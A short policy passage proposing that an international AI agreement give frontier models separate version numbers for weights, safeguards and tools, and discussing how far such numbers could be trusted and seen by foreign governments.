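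An AI agreement could give each frontier model separate numbers for its weights, its safeguards and its tools. The company would change a part's number whenever it altered that part so much that the tests behind the last notice no longer applied. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters, only the safeguards number would have changed. A foreign official could then have asked what had happened, while competitors and attackers would have learned nothing from the number itself.

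The company would decide whether its old tests still applied, so the numbers would be only as reliable as the authority that inspects the company. In the United States, CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, but it does not certify how the developers manage updates. A foreign government could also see the numbers only in products it can use. Nobody abroad could have read the number of a model like Mythos Preview in March 2026, when only Anthropic's staff had access to it.
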